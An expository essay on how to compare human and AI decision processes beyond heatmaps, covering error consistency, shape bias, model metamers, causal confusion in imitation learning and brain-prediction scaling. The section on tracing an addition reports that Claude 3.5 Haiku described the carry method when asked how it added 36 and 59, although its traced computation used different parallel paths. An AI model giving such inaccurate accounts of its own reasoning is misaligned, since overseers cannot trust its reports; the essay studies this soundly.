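Suppose a radiologist and a pneumothorax model read the same 100 X-rays, and their heatmaps match on every one. The radiologist gets 90 right and the model gets 80. If the radiologist misses very small pneumothoraces and the model misses the ones without a chest drain, they will mostly fail on different patients, and the heatmaps won't show that difference.

Error consistency measures how far two decision makers get the same items right and wrong, beyond what their accuracy predicts. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, calculate it with Cohen's kappa, the same chance-corrected measure that researchers use to compare rationales. Here the observed agreement is the share of items that both get right or both get wrong. If their accuracies are p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>, the share expected by chance is

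expected agreement = p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)

For the radiologist and the model, the agreement expected by chance is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If they share only two misses, both are right on 72 of the 100 X-rays and both are wrong on two, so the observed agreement is also 0.74 and kappa is 0. If they share eight misses, the observed agreement is 0.86 and kappa is (0.86 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.46.

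When a task has many possible answers, kappa does not distinguish between different wrong ones. If a person calls a dog a cat and a model calls it a truck, their errors still count as consistent.

Geirhos and colleagues regard consistent errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. Their example is two sorting programs, Quicksort and Mergesort, which always return the same list but use different steps. In Pylyshyn's terms, the programs are weakly but not strongly equivalent. Error consistency is therefore better for ruling out a shared process than for establishing one.

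The researchers compared people with networks trained to classify photographs. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as car or dog. In the largest experiment, ten people and the networks classified 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

| Pair | Error consistency (κ) |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet (2012) and a person | 0.080 |
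| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

CORnet-S is a network with feedback connections, designed to resemble the primate visual system. It ranked first on Brain-Score, a ranking of networks based heavily on how well they predict recordings from primate brains. Yet its errors were no more like people's errors than those of ResNet-50, an ordinary image classifier, and the two networks made very similar errors.

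More accurate networks did not make more humanlike errors on these pictures or on line drawings. They did on silhouettes, but on ordinary photographs their errors were less humanlike. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very likely use different strategies.

### Noise and unequal accuracy

Some of that gap comes from how kappa is calculated. In the X-ray example, kappa can't exceed about 0.62, even if the model misses all ten X-rays that the radiologist misses. The model is less accurate, so it also misses ten others, and each one counts as a disagreement.

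*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that if one decision maker is always right, kappa is 0 whatever the other one does. Low kappas are therefore hard to interpret when the networks are much less accurate than the people, as they were on the silhouettes (0.54 against 0.75).

Klein and colleagues also interpret kappa as the fraction of items on which one decision maker copies another's results. This holds if the two are equally accurate and the copier is right or wrong independently on the remaining items. The kappa of 0.331 between people is therefore what copying about a third of the results would produce. The researchers recommend choosing items that people get right half the time, because kappa then keeps this meaning even if the model's accuracy differs from people's.

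Kappa is also noisy. In simulations with 400 items, its 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in a large 2021 benchmark. That benchmark typically had only four to six people per experiment. When Klein and colleagues reanalyzed it, the overall gap between people and machines remained, but many differences between models were not statistically significant. A ranking of models by how humanlike their errors are may therefore be mostly noise.

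*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes at least part of the original gap to differences in accuracy. It compares networks with decisions decoded from monkeys' brain activity. Kappa averaged 0.13 between a network and a monkey, 0.22 between the monkeys and 0.23 between networks. This gap is smaller than the original one, and the networks agree with each other only slightly more than the monkeys do.

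A gap remains with newer models and harder pictures. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of distorted images for models trained on web-scale data, reports kappas between 0.15 and 0.45 for people and models. These aren't directly comparable with the 2020 figures because the pictures differ.

### Shape against texture

Cue-conflict images combine one object's shape with another's texture, such as the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. Someone who answers "cat" is using shape, and someone who answers "elephant" is using texture.

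A heatmap is a poor way to tell whether a decision relied on shape or texture, because both are in the same place. A model that uses only an animal's skin and a person who uses only its outline could both have maps that are bright over the whole animal. Putting shape and texture in conflict solves this problem because the two processes then give different answers.

Researchers summarize the results as shape bias, the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) reports a shape bias of 0.96 for people and 0.60 for a large version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions.

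Shape bias counts only the answers that match an image's shape or texture. A model that chose the shape on 60 images, the texture on 40 and something unrelated on the other 1,100 would also score 0.60. Interpreting shape bias therefore requires knowing the model's accuracy as well.

Wolff and colleagues found that CLIP behaved much more like people when they blurred images slightly before giving them to the model, without any further training. Its error consistency with people, averaged over 17 experiments, rose from 0.28 to 0.37. The previous record was 0.31, held by Imagen, an image-generation model. Blurring also raised CLIP's shape bias, because it removes fine texture and leaves the outline.

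Wolff and colleagues argue that Imagen makes human-like errors because it shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which acts much like a blur. When they shrank CLIP's images to the same size, its error consistency rose to 0.35. Other researchers had suggested that Imagen made these errors because it had learned to generate images, which would have been a clue about how human vision works.

This result is a reason for caution about error consistency as well as about Imagen. CLIP's network was the same with and without the blur, so it applied the same steps to the image. However, the human eye and the early stages of vision also lose fine detail, especially when a picture appears for only 200 milliseconds, and the best blur for CLIP roughly matched that loss. Blurred CLIP is therefore probably closer to people in the information it receives, which is part of the decision process, but the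 gain is not evidence that it combines that information as people do.

### Images that are equivalent only to a model

Two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look exactly the same color. Vision scientists call such pairs metamers and use them to learn what information the eye discards. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*.

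The researchers started with a natural image and recorded a network's activity at one of its layers. Then they took an image of random noise and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activity at that layer. The later layers therefore receive nearly the same input from both images, so the network gives them the same label. The researchers then asked people to classify images made this way.

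Model metamers are inputs generated to produce nearly the same activity in a network layer as a natural image or sound. People could often recognize images matched at early layers, but most of those matched at late layers looked like meaningless patterns. Networks that process sound gave similar results. Metamers made for one network were often unrecognizable to other networks, so networks seem to differ in which differences they ignore. Training networks to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to an image made their metamers easier for people to recognize, although people still recognized them less well than the networks did.

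Metamers, which are different inputs that a process treats as the same, can show what the process ignores. Overlap between human and model attention maps can't measure this. A pneumothorax model could highlight the lung edge on every real X-ray and still treat a patch of static as equivalent to that edge. That would be good reason to doubt that the model represents the edge as a radiologist does.

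The test is limited because metamers look nothing like the images a model normally receives. A network might use much the same features as people on photographs and behave strangely only on synthetic patterns. Metamers are strong evidence against a complete match between the two processes, but weaker evidence about how the processes differ on ordinary images.

### Letting a copied driver drive

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two models that learn to drive by copying a human driver. One is given a view of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other is given only the road. The first model can use the light to predict braking in the recordings almost perfectly. On the road it won't brake for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only after the car has started to brake. The second model has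 to learn to brake for pedestrians, so it drives better even though it has less information.

The car example is an illustration, and the experiments used simpler tasks, including Atari games in which the researchers added the player's previous action to the screen. Models given the previous action predicted the expert's moves well on recorded games but did worse when they played the games themselves.

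To fix this, the researchers trained one model that could act on many different subsets of the available information. They then found out which subset worked by letting the model play a few games or by asking an expert what to do in selected situations. They couldn't identify the right subset from recordings alone, because the right cue and the wrong one both predicted the expert's actions.

A gaze comparison would probably reveal a model's reliance on the dashboard light, because drivers don't stare at it before they brake. It would be much less useful for a cue without a specific location, such as the motion of the whole scene. A driver who is already slowing down usually keeps slowing down, so a model could predict braking from that motion. Its attribution map might be brightest on the car ahead, where the motion is easy to detect and where drivers also look. Letting the model control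 the car would expose the problem, because the model would then have to start braking itself.

### Tracing an addition

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers built a more interpretable copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose internal activity is divided into features that often have a recognizable meaning. They then graphed which features influenced which others on the way to a particular answer. To check a graph, they suppressed features in the original model and tested whether its output changed as the graph predicted.

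In one example, the model added 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path estimated the rough size of the sum, and another worked out the last digit from the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

The model's explanation is the one most people would give, and all the numbers in it are right. If a person and the model each marked the digits they had used, both would mark all four. Their marks and explanations would match perfectly even if the person had carried the 1 and the model hadn't. The model presumably learned to explain the sum from text written by people, and to calculate it by having to predict the right number.

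This is much stronger evidence about a model's process than any heatmap, but the researchers reported that their method gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The copy also doesn't reproduce the original model perfectly, so the graph may leave out some of the calculation.

The method also can't be applied to people. The main reason to think people carry the 1 is that they say they do, and their reports could be as unreliable as the model's. Many people probably estimate a sum and then fix the last digit.

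People's errors on 36 + 59 would help distinguish the two processes. Forgetting to carry would give 85 but wouldn't explain an answer of 105, whereas combining the right last digit with a poor estimate could produce either answer. Carrying should also make 36 + 59 harder than 31 + 52, which needs no carrying, while the parallel paths give no obvious reason for such a difference. Tracing shows which process the model uses, and a test like this could show whether people use the same one.

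### Whether better models become less human

If there were one best way to recognize objects, models should become more like people as they improve. Fel and colleagues tested this in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* by comparing the gradient maps of 84 image networks with maps of the parts people had selected as important. The paper also introduced their method for training networks on human maps.

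The networks' overlap with the human maps rose with accuracy at first and then fell. DenseNet121 matched people best, reaching 38% of the human ceiling. ConvNeXt, the most accurate network at 85.8%, reached only 22% of the ceiling, the same as BagNet33, which was 63% accurate. Only 42 of the 84 networks matched people better than did an average of the human maps, which is the same for every picture.

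These maps are open to the usual doubts about attribution. Gradients tend to get noisier in deeper networks, so the maps could have become less human-like even if what the networks use didn't change. Fel and colleagues therefore added an experiment that doesn't need attribution maps. They distinguish *where* the important features are from *how* an observer turns them into a decision, and they tested the second by controlling how much of each object was visible.

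The researchers showed 199 people pictures in which between 1% and 100% of the object's pixels were visible, starting with the most important, against a background of noise. People had 550 milliseconds to say whether the object was an animal. The researchers plotted accuracy against the share of pixels visible, and did the same for each network. Here too, the more accurate networks tended to have less human-like curves, and BagNet33's curve was closest to people's.

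Networks trained on human maps had more human-like curves, even though the training did not reward this. This is encouraging, but it may not be independent evidence about how the networks reach their decisions. The training made them rely on the parts that people consider important. The test then showed them those same parts, so they should do better with few pixels visible even if they combine the features in an entirely different way from people.

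Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) make the broader case in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026. They use human importance maps and two sets of recordings from the inferotemporal cortex, a part of the monkey brain involved in recognizing objects. For one set of recordings, networks' predictions improved as their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, rose to about 70%, then got worse as accuracy rose further.

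The other set of recordings showed a similar reversal. The researchers tested hundreds of networks, 111 of which were as accurate as people. EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperformed people, predicted the brain recordings about as well as MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019.

Linsley and colleagues suggest that accurate networks have learned visual strategies that people don't use, such as relying on background textures and watermarks. Fel and colleagues had raised the related possibility that newer networks gain accuracy partly by exploiting shortcuts in ImageNet. If so, the trend comes from optimizing networks for a flawed test, and a better test might produce a different trend.

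The strongest opposing evidence comes from Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*. They tested more than 600 networks on eight sets of brain recordings from monkeys and people. For each network, they fitted a regression from its internal features to the brain's responses and measured how well it predicted responses to new pictures. The scores followed a curve of the form

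S = E − A(X + 10<sup>λ</sup>)<sup>−α</sup>

where *X* is the amount of training data, the number of parameters or the computing power used in training. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. As *X* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the score levels off at *E*. More accurate networks also had higher average scores, with diminishing returns near the top. So Gokce and colleagues found a plateau where Linsley and colleagues found a decline.

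Part of the disagreement may come from how each group summarizes its results. Gokce and colleagues average over many brain regions and types of recording, and they fit curves to a large family of networks with systematically varied training. Linsley and colleagues describe a decline in one brain region, and their trend lines follow the best-scoring networks at each level of accuracy. Both groups agree that making networks more accurate no longer makes them much better at predicting the brain.

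Linsley and colleagues also acknowledge earlier studies in which more accurate networks made more human-like errors. Error consistency and map overlap can therefore move in opposite directions as models improve, so it is necessary to specify the measure when claiming that models are becoming more or less human.

Predicting brain activity is weak evidence of a shared process, because the prediction score can rise without any change to the network. The largest gains in Gokce and colleagues' study came from using more brain data to fit the regression that predicts brain activity from the network's activity. Replacing the simple regression with a more flexible one raised the score on one set of monkey recordings from 0.801 to 0.846. Training the networks themselves on brain recordings produced only small gains. For one vision transformer, the average score rose from 0.529 to 0.535 while its accuracy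 fell from 78.3% to 76.9%.

Gokce and colleagues say that better prediction alone does not show that the mechanisms match. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and calls for stricter criteria, including causal tests. The 2020 results for CORnet-S illustrate the problem, since the model made the same errors as ResNet-50 even though it led a ranking based largely on brain recordings.

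### Right answers from other cues

A model whose attribution map overlaps little with the human map can still be right, and its reasons may still be good. *GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) gives two examples from a vision-language model answering questions about photographs. When asked what type of tennis court a picture showed, the model correctly said clay. Its map highlighted the orange surface and the lines, while the human map highlighted the player. The model also correctly answered whether some rowers were going forward or backward. Its map highlighted the oars and the splash, but people had focused on the boat.

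In the tennis example, the model's cues seem better than the human ones, because a player reveals little about what a court is made of. But the difference may come from a gap in the human map rather than a different process. The human maps come from the dataset by Das and colleagues, in which people sharpened parts of a blurred photograph. An orange court is still orange when blurred, so people could have used its color without sharpening it.

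These two cases were also hand-picked. In deletion and insertion tests across the dataset, the human maps were better than GLIMPSE's maps at identifying the regions the model depended on, even though the rank correlation between the two sets of maps was only 0.25.

*Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) found something similar when comparing how people and models describe scenes. Recent models had largely stopped making the other errors the study tracked, but they still sometimes relied on different parts of the image than people did. This error contributed least to the differences between the models' descriptions and people's, which suggests that two descriptions can be similar even when they are based on different parts of the scene.

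### Attending to the right option and choosing another

*Mind's Eye* (Sinha, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 800 visual puzzles, such as imagining how a folded sheet of paper will look or finding the rotated copy of a shape. People averaged about 80%, and the best models scored below 50%. The models tested, which included GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 2.5, are now dated, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

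The researchers measured how much attention went to the correct option while a model wrote out its reasoning on 200 of the puzzles. When the model was right, it gave more attention to the correct option than to the wrong ones (0.24 against 0.16). When it was wrong, it gave almost the same attention to the correct option (0.17) as to the one it chose (0.18). Attention to the correct option correlated with accuracy at 0.34. The reported accuracy was 35.7% on the quarter of puzzles where that attention was highest.

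That last figure is hard to reconcile with the others. The model got 87 of the 200 puzzles right, or 43.5%. If accuracy rises with attention, the model should do better than that on the quarter of puzzles with the most attention, probably about 65% given the correlation of 0.34. Even 65% would be well below the human average, so the main point probably holds, but the gap between the model and people may be much smaller than published.

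Sinha and colleagues conclude that the models can find the relevant information but can't reason about it reliably. They describe attention to the correct option as necessary but not sufficient for a correct answer. The data support "not sufficient", since the model sometimes attended to the correct option and chose another. Showing that the attention is necessary would require an experiment that blocked it and checked whether the model then failed. The attention could also result from the decision, because a model that has already settled on option C may attend to C while writing about it.

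The benchmark also provides evidence about which problems are harder, one kind of evidence Pylyshyn recommended for comparing processes. People's accuracy fell from above 80% on easy puzzles to as low as 25% on hard ones, while the models' accuracy stayed about the same. Sinha and colleagues take this as a sign that the models lack the basic operations people use, such as mental rotation.

But many of the models were close to guessing even on the easy puzzles, so their scores could not fall much on the hard ones. A model that matched people's overall score of 80% but did equally well on easy and hard puzzles would be much better evidence of a different process.
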